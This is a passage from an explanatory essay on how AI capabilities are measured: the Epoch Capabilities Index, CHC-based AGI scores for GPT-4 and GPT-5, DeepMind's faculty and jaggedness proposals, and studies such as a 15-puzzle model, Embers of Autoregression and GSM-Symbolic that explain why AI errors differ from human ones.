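Epoch AI offers two explanations for the main component that closely resemble the dispute over g. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and developers do all that work because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look about the same either way. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.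 Developers' heavy spending on specialized training data also supports the contingent explanation, though they might spend the money even if such training generalized well. Researchers could train a model intensively on one subject and see what happens to its performance on others, an experiment psychologists can't run on people.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the main factor into a single score for each model. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Few models have taken all of them, and old benchmarks become useless once every new model gets nearly full marks, so a simple average would not work. Epoch AI instead uses item response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. The formula is

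expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A statistical program estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the published scores, so a model gets a high ECI by doing well on benchmarks where other models score low.

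Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that scores 150 on the index should get 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model would have to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

The index's numbers are arbitrary because Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and scaled every other score to match. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing between scores also depends on the statistical model, much as a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 85 to 100. The formula also gives each AI model a single capability score for all benchmarks. Epoch AI reasonably assumed this because the correlations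 between benchmarks were high, but an index built on that assumption can't serve as further evidence that AI ability is one-dimensional.

Epoch AI also calculates separate scores for some subjects. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came top of the overall index, Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports, but not of every subject:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Software engineering |
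|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Someone choosing a model for programming by its overall score would pick Astra, even though Fable 5.1 did better on programming benchmarks. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 167 that is as steep as ARC-AGI, the formula predicts 50% for Fable 5.1 and 35% for Astra. But the difference might be partly noise. Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend* shows 90% intervals of about three points either way for the overall scores of 2026 models, and subject scores are based on fewer benchmarks.

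Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that a mathematics score of 170 means Astra does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with an overall score of 170. The score compares Astra with other models and uses no human baseline, so it also does not show that Astra is further ahead of people in mathematics than in programming. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 lead the overall index, but neither met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested them on the organization's work.

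### A strong general factor with uneven abilities

A general factor across models means that a model that is better at one thing is usually better at most others. It does not mean that any one model stands equally high, compared with people, in each ability. Here are three imaginary models, with the human baseline at 100:

| Ability | Human baseline | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
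| Mathematics | 100 | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| Writing | 100 | 70 | 110 | 150 |
| Spatial puzzles | 100 | 20 | 35 | 50 |

Each model scores higher than the one before it on all three tests. Mathematics rises by 60, writing by 40 and puzzles by 15 from Model 1 to Model 2, and by the same amounts from Model 2 to Model 3. The correlation between each pair of tests is therefore exactly 1, and a single factor explains 100% of the variance, more than in any real study. Yet Model 3 is twice as good as people at mathematics and half as good at spatial puzzles.

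This happens because a correlation doesn't depend on the average or spread of each test. Adding 100 points to every model's puzzle score would put all three above the human baseline and leave the factor analysis unchanged. Conversely, models that all exceeded people at everything, but each with different strengths, might have no general factor.

To compare AI with people, researchers need human scores in the data. In August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added scores for nine human groups, from the average person to committees of experts, in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026). A single scale could not fit both people and models. Most people score nearly full marks on ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, while many models do the opposite. In Epoch AI's formula, whoever has the higher capability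 should do better on every benchmark, so no choice of numbers can reproduce both results.

The researchers therefore scored every test-taker on four abilities instead of one. The best models scored above all nine human groups on the ability the researchers called scientific knowledge and reasoning. On one chemistry benchmark, the top model got 81% and experts in the field got 43%. The researchers doubt that these results reflect skill at doing science, since such questions mainly test recall across a whole field. On abstract puzzles, models had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts. On long practical tasks, they were about level with a skilled generalist.

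The exact placements are uncertain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the researchers had to add assumptions to get a single set of axes, including that experts are at least as good as ordinary people on every axis. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs put the best models below the average person on the puzzles. The raw scores on ARC-AGI and GPQA show the problem with a single scale without any of this analysis.

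## Two tests of AI modelled on human cognition

A single scale fits people and AI models badly, so some researchers test AI on one human ability at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models this way in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out a stricter procedure for testing people and AI side by side, but did not score any models. Both groups started from a list of ten abilities taken from research on human minds.

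### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues use CHC theory to divide the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten domains, each worth 10 points. An AI that scores all 100 points counts as AGI. They weight the domains equally to favour breadth, but accept that other weights would also be reasonable. Many of the tasks look easy, such as saying whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, or naming a person the AI met yesterday.

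| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, what others believe | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
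| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

(Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 comes from an earlier version of these scores.) Of the 30 points GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 13 came from mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning. Another ten came from sight and hearing, which GPT-4 lacked when Hendrycks and colleagues scored it. GPT-5 was no better than GPT-4 at storing memories, retrieving them or working fast.

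GPT-5's performance also varied widely within domains. It scored zero on at least one ability in seven of the ten. In on-the-spot reasoning, it got full marks for deduction, planning and judging what other people believe, half marks for induction, and nothing for adaptation. Adaptation is tested by tasks like the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker has to work out the sorting rule after being told only whether each card is in the right place. GPT-5 also transcribed speech well but scored zero on rhythm and on judging music. In memory retrieval, it got points only for fluency and none for avoiding invented facts.

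A model can score zero in a domain and still have some of the ability being tested. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning, but *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark on which people average 88.9%. (Adam Khoja also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*.) A domain's name can also be misleading about which ability a model lacks. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic test of reasoning about patterns, top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given a written description of each puzzle instead of the picture. With the description they beat most people, so their lower scores on the pictures were probably due to poor visual perception rather than poor reasoning.

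Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, but they don't provide a fixed set of questions with an automatic score. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, but two graders may disagree by a few points.

It is also unclear how people would score. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, 100% represents someone who has mastered every part of the test, which is a higher bar than having a college degree. Many educated adults would presumably lose points on calculus or musical judgment. Each domain is also capped at 10 points, so a model that knows school mathematics thoroughly gets the same mathematics score as one that proves new theorems. The cap doesn't matter for judging whether an AI has every human ability, but it makes the AI's abilities look more even than they are.

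### Capability contortions

The score of zero for memory storage may surprise people who have used a chatbot that seemed to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this apparent memory to "capability contortions", in which a model's strength in one ability compensates for the lack of another.

Hendrycks and colleagues' main example is the context window, the text that a model can take in at once. A model's weights don't change after training, so it doesn't learn anything permanent from a conversation. But a modern context window is large enough for a programmer to paste in an entire codebase, or the notes from earlier sessions, and the model will work as if it remembered them. They count this as using working memory in place of long-term memory. This takes a lot of computation, the model has trouble attending to so much text, and they expect the method to fail on tasks that require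 days or weeks of accumulated experience.

Their other example is web search. A model that tends to invent facts can look them up instead, which hides its inability to reliably recall what its weights contain. Search also hides the model's lack of memory for private experiences, such as last Tuesday's meeting, which it can't look up on the web.

People use notes and search engines too, so it is debatable whether a workaround should count against an AI. Burnell and colleagues would test a system together with its built-in tools, so a model that stores and retrieves notes well might do well on their memory tests and still get a zero from Hendrycks and colleagues. Notes are probably enough for many jobs. One of the memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI* is to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week, and a written note would be enough for that. It is much less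 clear that notes could replace learning through practice. Someone with severe amnesia would have a hard time learning a trade from a diary, even if it helps them keep appointments.

Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that the total score can mislead. An AI with 90% overall and nothing for memory storage would still have a form of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. Fourati's stricter measure, which gave GPT-5 24%, gives GPT-4 only 7%. But this kind of average is very sensitive to scores near zero. Take the geometric mean, one of the averages in Fourati's range, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero would make the result zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Here is what happens to GPT-5's results if its memory storage score changes and everything else in the table above stays the same:

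| Memory storage score | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 57% | 15% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

Most of the improvement comes from the first percentage point, and nobody grading by hand can tell a score of 0.0001% from 1%. It is right to penalize a missing ability, as strict averages do, but the exact figure they give for GPT-5 doesn't mean much.

### No scores for newer models

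GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and several generations of models have followed it. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and found that the model had not been directly evaluated on some of the proposed dimensions. The profile in the table therefore dates from 2025, and today's models may not have exactly the same gaps.

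Khoja and Hiscott predicted that ordinary engineering would be enough to close the gaps in vision, hearing, speed and working memory, and to stop models inventing facts. GPT-5 was already well ahead of its predecessors on several of these. On MindCube, a benchmark that tests keeping track of one's position in space, it scored 59.7%, compared with 38.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Claude models invented facts much less often than OpenAI's, which suggested that the problem was solvable. Only memory storage seemed to need a breakthrough, about as big as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024.

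Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A later note on the essay by Khoja and Hiscott adds that newer models had made Khoja more confident in this forecast, but gives no new scores. A model scoring above 95% could still lack some human abilities. Each domain is worth 10 points, so the model could lose almost half the points for memory storage if it lost hardly any elsewhere.

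### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues say that existing tests of progress toward AGI leave out parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses. They add two that combine the others, problem solving and social cognition.

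This list also has ten entries, but they differ considerably from Hendrycks and colleagues'. Speed accounts for a tenth of the score in *A Definition of AGI*, while Burnell and colleagues measure it separately, on the grounds that it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They count social cognition as a faculty, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread it over general knowledge, vision and reasoning. Mathematics has its own entry only in *A Definition of AGI*, and metacognition only on Burnell and colleagues' list. Both groups drew on decades of psychology and published within half a year of each other, so the differences are good evidence that psychologists have not settled what belongs on such a list.

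Burnell and colleagues propose testing an AI on many tasks for each faculty, giving the same tasks to a large sample of people, and comparing the results. The tasks should be secret, because the answers to public ones may be in a model's training data. An independent group should check the tasks. They should range from easy to very hard for people and come in several formats, since a model may be good at multiple choice but bad at writing out the same answer. The people must get the same instructions and answer format as the AI.

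The result for each faculty is the percentage of people whom the AI outperforms. Burnell and colleagues describe three imaginary systems.

An AI system that is below the human median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work, however good it was at everything else.

Another system is above the median in all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues write that it can match at least half of the sample, which is correct for each faculty separately. But few people are below the median in every faculty, so most would still beat the system at something if it is only just above the median.

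The last system is in the 99th percentile in all ten faculties, so at most 1% of people beat it in any given one. Even if a different 1% beat it in each faculty, the other 90% of people would be no better than the system in any of the ten. Such a system comes much closer to what people usually mean by an AI that can do everything a human can.

The diagram of this last system shows a slightly different AI, one that beats the best person in the sample at everything. This is harder with a larger sample. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 people will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. An AI 3 standard deviations above the average would usually pass with the small sample and fail with the large one.

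All these comparisons use one score per faculty, but perception alone covers abilities as different as telling colours apart and locating a sound. Burnell and colleagues suggest that the simplest way to get a score is to combine the results of all the tasks in a faculty. A system could then score above the median in perception because it reads extremely well, even if it can't tell where a noise is coming from. Researchers would also have to look at the separate tasks to find out whether an AI has every human ability.

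They can't do this properly yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and said they were working with academics to fill them. Several of these abilities would be among the hardest for a chatbot's users to judge for themselves.

### The jaggedness index

A profile of ten or more scores is hard to compare with another profile, so Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, reduce it to one number. They start with the model's z-score on each task, its distance from the human average in standard deviations. They then clip the z-scores at a limit C, for example 3, so that anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the clipped scores:

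J = √( [(z₁ − m)² + (z₂ − m)² + … + (zₙ − m)²] / n )

Here z₁ to zₙ are the clipped z-scores on n tasks, and m is their average. J ranges from 0, for a perfectly even model, to C, when half the scores are C and the other half are −C.

Their worked example compares two Google models on AIME 2025 (a 15-question mathematics contest for strong school students) and ARC-AGI-1 (a set of visual puzzles).

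| Test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the z-score is (13.20 − 6.24)/3.5 = 1.99 in mathematics and (41 − 64.2)/22.8 = −1.02 on the puzzles. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, (1.99 + 1.02)/2, or about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro has z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, so its J is (2.29 − 0.47)/2 = 0.91. The newer model is better at both tasks, and its scores are more even because it improved more on the puzzles.

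Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method, and two tasks are far too few to tell whether AI is becoming more even. Suppose we add a third task, long-term memory, and both models score −3 on it. J would then be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, making the newer model more jagged even though it is still better at two of the tasks and no worse at the third. The memory scores are invented, but GPT-5's zero for memory storage shows that such a gap is realistic.

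The tests also have a ceiling. Full marks on AIME 2025 give a z-score of 2.50, and full marks on ARC-AGI-1 give 1.57. Gemini 3 Pro already had 14.25 out of 15 in mathematics, so almost any later improvement had to be on the puzzles. Part of the apparent smoothing therefore came from the choice of tests. A model with full marks on both would still have a J of 0.47, as if it had a weakness, just because the human average is further below full marks in mathematics than on the puzzles.

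The choice of comparison group also matters, because AIME entrants are much better at mathematics than most adults. If ordinary adults got one question right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, both models would score far above the limit in mathematics. With scores clipped at 3, J would be 2.01 for the first model and 1.26 for the second. The second model would still be less jagged than the first, but both would look considerably more jagged than they do when compared with AIME entrants.

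Clipping prevents a single task at which computers are thousands of times better than people, such as multiplying long numbers, from outweighing all the others. But it also makes very capable systems look perfectly even. A future AI with z-scores of 4, 15 and 200 would have a J of 0, since all three would be clipped to 3. Morris and colleagues call the limit somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, or using a measure based on medians instead.

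J also doesn't measure whether an AI has every human ability. That depends on its lowest z-score, which has to be at least 0 if the baseline is the average person. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores below 0 on the puzzles and Gemini 3 Pro scores at least 0 on both tasks, but the fall in J doesn't prove this. J would have fallen even further, to 0.51, if Gemini 2.5 Pro had instead got worse at mathematics until it was no better than the average entrant. The lowest scores on a long list of tasks would better show whether AI is closing its gaps.

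### Whether human tests suit machines

All of these proposals depend on human categories and tests. In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop evaluating AI with tests made for people. They write that a heart rate monitor on a robot arm may show a number even though the robot has no pulse. Olawale Salaudeen co-authored both this paper and *A Definition of AGI*.

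Their clearest example is the personality questionnaire, which asks people to rate statements from 1 to 5 and includes opposites such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The scorer reverses the ratings for statements like the second, so a 4 counts as a 2. A program that answers 4 to everything therefore averages 3 on each pair of opposites. Human averages in one large sample were between 2.89 and 3.66, depending on the trait, so the program looks like a typical person although it only repeated a number. Researchers have seen some language models do much the same.

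To rule this out, Sühr and colleagues want researchers to check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if test-takers with the same level of an ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. For example, a person who can repeat a list of 20 words after an hour probably has a good memory in general, and will also remember some of what happened this week. A language model can repeat the list perfectly while it is still in the context window, but forget the whole conversation once the session ends. The same score is therefore evidence of a good general memory in the person but not in the model. The underlying question is whether a test measures what its designers intend, which *Measuring what Matters* (2025) calls construct validity.

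The usual reply is that people can't compare AI with humans, or forecasts of AGI with each other, unless they agree on what to measure. Khoja and Hiscott say that "apples-to-apples comparisons" need a testable definition, even if it doesn't capture exactly what everyone means by AGI. Morris and colleagues mention databases of job skills as an alternative to lists from psychology, but these are also lists of what humans do. One has 232 work activities and another about 14,000 skills, which is a lot to test, and the lists go out of date as AI changes the jobs.

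Sühr and colleagues would rather find the traits on which AI models differ from one another and build new tests for those. That seems a better way to study AI for its own sake, and may well predict a model's behaviour better. But it wouldn't show whether AI has every human ability, because that requires testing human abilities. It doesn't require the AI and the person to use the same mental process. Burnell and colleagues deliberately ask only what a system can accomplish. Sühr and colleagues accept that comparing scores on human tests can give useful information about what models can do, but they object to treating a score as proof of a human trait.

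The objection should still change how much weight a result gets. Repeatedly failing a task that most adults can do is fairly convincing evidence that a model lacks something people have, even if the test's designers misnamed what is missing, as with the puzzles that models could solve only in writing. A high score is weaker evidence that a model has an ability. A few questions can test a broad ability in people because someone who answers them correctly can usually do similar things too. With a machine, this has to be checked each time, so it takes many varied tasks to show that it has the ability.

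François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, took a position between the two sides in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can look at a human intelligence test, work out the solution themselves and write it into a program, as one did with analogy problems in the 1960s. The score then reflects the developer's intelligence. Chollet proposed using what psychologists know about designing tests to write new ones for AI, which would measure how well a system acquires new skills instead of what it already knows.

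Lists of human abilities are least useful for finding abilities that people don't have. Morris and colleagues call this an "anthropomorphization trap", in which researchers look only for human-like strengths and weaknesses. Burnell and colleagues expect AI to develop abilities that fit none of their ten faculties, and want later versions of the list to include them. They have already addressed one such ability, taking in text directly, by requiring an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. This is a sensible minimum, but it wouldn't distinguish a model that reads one page in the time a person needs from a model that reads a thousand.

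## A small model trained on a sliding puzzle, and why AI errors differ from human ones

A checklist of human abilities can show that a model has a gap, but not how the gap arose. It may have arisen because the process that produces AI differs from the one that produced human minds. This is hard to check in a commercial model, which has learned from more text than anyone could read. For *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a language model from scratch on data so simple that a reader can follow the whole process.

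### Learning the 15 puzzle from written solutions

The 15 puzzle is a 4 × 4 grid with 15 numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they run in order from 1 to 15. Bhatia invented a language of 17 symbols for writing down solutions: the 15 tile numbers, a blank for the empty square, and a full stop. The first 16 symbols of each "sentence" give the starting board, square by square. Each later symbol names the tile that moves next, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. For example, if only tile 15 is out of place, the sentence starts with the numbers 1 to 14, a blank, and 15 for the board, followed by 15 again for the single move and a full stop.

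A conventional program solved a million random boards, and Bhatia trained a GPT (the type of network behind ChatGPT) to predict the next symbol in these solutions. The GPT wasn't given the rules or the goal. Before training, most of its moves were impossible. Afterwards, it solved 99.9% of random boards it hadn't been trained on. In a test on 3,000 of them, it matched the program's moves exactly 2,996 times, found another route twice and failed twice. It can't have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Only the first 16 symbols show the board, so to avoid impossible moves in a solution of 88 moves, the GPT must somehow keep track of where the tiles are.

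Bhatia then gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. On an already solved board, it should have produced a full stop straight away, but it played on and lost again. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

### Why it fails on the easiest boards

Random boards are rarely close to solved. Most need at least 30 moves even with perfect play, and only about one in three million needs 20 or fewer. A million random boards have less than a one in three chance of including even one that close, so the model had probably never started from one.

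In another sense, the model had encountered boards one move from the solution a million times, since every solution passes through one. But it had to infer those positions from a scrambled starting board and a long list of moves, and it had never seen one written out at the start of a sentence. Training only rewarded the model for continuing sentences that began with a scrambled board, and what it learned worked for those.

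A person who has learned the puzzle knows that the aim is to get the tiles in order, and can check any board against that aim, whether at the start or after 80 moves. Knowing this would not have changed the model's training score, because its training data almost certainly never had a full stop right after the starting board. People can have somewhat similar gaps. For example, a pianist who knows a piece by heart may be unable to start in the middle. But the pianist knows when the piece is over, and people usually learn easy boards before hard ones, whereas Bhatia's model does worse on easy boards than on hard ones.

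The same thing can happen with real data. Mitchell describes in The Yale Review a neural network that was very good at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, partly because it used the presence of a ruler as a sign of malignancy. Rulers appeared more often in the training photographs of malignant lesions.

Bhatia's model was trained on only one puzzle, and adding a few thousand nearly solved boards to its training data would probably fix its errors. The forum post *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* describes several full-size models from early 2025 that failed at a sliding puzzle and other simple tasks. Its author is certain that training on these tasks would fix the failures. The worry is that the models' other training had not already done so, which makes it doubtful that they could handle a problem nobody had trained them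 for.

### Common answers and rare ones

If ability follows the training data, a full-size language model should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this in *Embers of Autoregression* and tested it on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They took their approach from cognitive science, where researchers often explain a mind by the problems it developed to solve. The same reasoning explains why Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds a year, remembers places better than the scrub jay, which relies much less on hidden food.

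They used tasks with one definite answer, where it should not matter how common the text is. It mattered a great deal for GPT-4:

| Task | Common text or version | Rare text or version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

In one test, GPT-4 had to decode a sentence by shifting each letter back through the alphabet. Shifts of 13 are over a hundred times more common online than shifts of 12. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly produced "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A person who made mistakes would probably get some letters wrong and leave a misspelled but recognizable sentence. GPT-4 wrote a fluent sentence with a different meaning, which is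 a natural mistake for a system trained to produce likely text.

A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), tested o1, the first OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. The model did much better on many of the tasks but still showed the same pattern. It is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show whether the effect remains at all in 2026. Any remaining effect should matter little in practice, since a current model can write a short program to decode a cipher. The more lasting lesson for forecasting is that knowledge of the training data gave a reason to expect a shift of 12 to be harder than a shift of 13, which human ideas of difficulty did not.

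### Irrelevant details in word problems

*GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 Apple study by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, tested models on school arithmetic. The researchers turned 100 problems from a popular benchmark into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the names made little difference to the models' accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it.

The researchers then added a detail that didn't affect the answer. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% in the worst case. Providing eight worked solutions to versions of the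 same problem without the extra detail hardly helped most models.

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models had trained on problems containing only necessary information. If so, nearly every number in those problems was needed, and a model could do well without checking whether each one was relevant. This closely resembles the 15 puzzle, where the model never had to check whether the board was already solved. Mirzadeh and colleagues go further and conclude that language models match patterns instead of truly reasoning.

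That conclusion now looks too strong. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined how Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer network, solved such problems. The model first discarded the story's details, then planned which operations to use, put in the numbers and calculated. To locate the planning, they replaced the network's internal state for one problem with its state for a similar problem that needed one fewer operation. Doing this before layer 22 fully changed the result, but by layer 36 it had little effect, so the network must have formed its plan in between.

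Irrelevant clauses disrupted the planning step, where a small group of components picked them up. Strengthening some of these components recovered about half of the lost answers without retraining. So the model had an orderly method with one weak step, which "pattern matching" describes poorly.

Older models, such as Llama 3.3 from 2024, still make this mistake. *BanglaMATH* (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% of their accuracy when problems in Bangla included two irrelevant details. None of this evidence covers the best models of late 2026. The nearest evidence on those comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 elementary questions in groups of four close variants. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

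The five best models answered 96 to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant in a group right repeatedly, they succeeded on an average of 85.8% of groups. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved seeing, so simple questions in plain text now cause relatively few errors. These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy things, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models had answered wrong in the spring. The figures also don't show how fast models are improving, because one of those five was a small, cheap model and a single wrong answer in four attempts was enough to include a question.

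### Cognitive dark matter

Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, extend the argument from missing examples to missing abilities. Text records what people did or concluded much more than the thinking behind it. A model trained on it may miss abilities that are hard to infer from behaviour alone, which they call cognitive dark matter. They list metacognition, cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, abductive reasoning (inferring a new explanation from observations), social and common-sense reasoning, and emotional intelligence.

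Their main example is a chess app. They asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ten times each, for a web page for practising three checkmate-in-one positions. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with draggable pieces, but the positions were often invalid. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check, which can't happen in a legal game. The code had loaded a chess library that could have caught this error. When the researchers gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, repeated feedback, it kept using the same failing approach. They write that a novice programmer might never get the pieces to drag, but would at least check that the app served its purpose.

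Mineault and colleagues find a similar weakness in long tasks. They use METR's estimates of how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate drops to 80% and then to 50%. If the risk of failure were the same every minute, the 80% length would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the 50% length. A lower ratio means that the risk falls as the work goes on, perhaps because the worker notices mistakes and corrects them. The last column here follows from the curves they fitted:

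| | 80% length ÷ 50% length | Success on a task ten times the 50% length |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 0.32 | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 0.19 | 4% |
| People | 0.04 | 20% |

The 50% length grew from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, but the ratio stayed about the same. On this reading, models now make fewer mistakes per step but are no better at recovering from them. The human figure may be misleading, because some people in the sample may have been much more skilled than others. If so, the weaker ones would fail early, and the risk among those remaining would be lower even if nobody corrected a mistake.

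Mineault and colleagues want models to fail less often and in ways that people can detect and understand. They call the invalid chess positions "alien". Someone used to checking human work would probably test the dragging, which is hard to program, and assume the positions were valid. This is a good argument about supervision, and it fits the case of the consultants who trusted GPT-4's persuasive wrong answers. But people can learn where a new tool tends to go wrong, and a strange error does not necessarily reflect a bigger gap in ability than a familiar one.

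Their account of which abilities are missing is also less convincing than the chess example. They list understanding other minds as missing, yet Hendrycks and colleagues had already given GPT-5 full marks for judging what other people believe. The classification they use puts visual perception among the abilities AI has largely mastered, but Kelly and colleagues found that most of the remaining elementary errors were in visual perception. GPT-5 did score zero for adapting to a changed rule, which supports their claim about cognitive flexibility.

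### Whether strange errors mean less ability

Mitchell argues that models still fail in unhumanlike ways even as they improve. The same system can solve advanced mathematics and fail a school problem, or answer a question in one wording and not in another. Mitchell adds that skill at one thing does not predict skill at similar things in AI, as it does in people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, likewise said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Such unevenness is compatible with the strong general factor in benchmark scores, because those scores are averages over many questions. A model can beat its predecessor on nearly every benchmark and still fail a question very like one it has just answered.

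But many of these specific failures no longer occur. Mineault and colleagues expected that a new model might fix the chess app before readers saw their paper, and claimed only that it is hard to predict what models will fail at. That claim is fair but hard to refute, because anyone can replace each fixed failure with a new example. A better test is whether new models also do well on fresh questions that their developers have not seen. The high single-try scores on Humanity's First Exam, most of which is secret, are encouraging.

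People also make systematic errors that would look absurd to an outsider. McCoy and colleagues point to the blind spot in each eye, a taste for fatty food that was useful when food was scarce, and back pain, which is partly caused by a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Many people also fail at the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, when it has eight discs, even if they understand the rules. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* replies that human weakness is no excuse, because nobody wants an AGI that forgets to carry the one in basic arithmetic. That is a reasonable demand of a product, but a comparison with people has to count human errors too.

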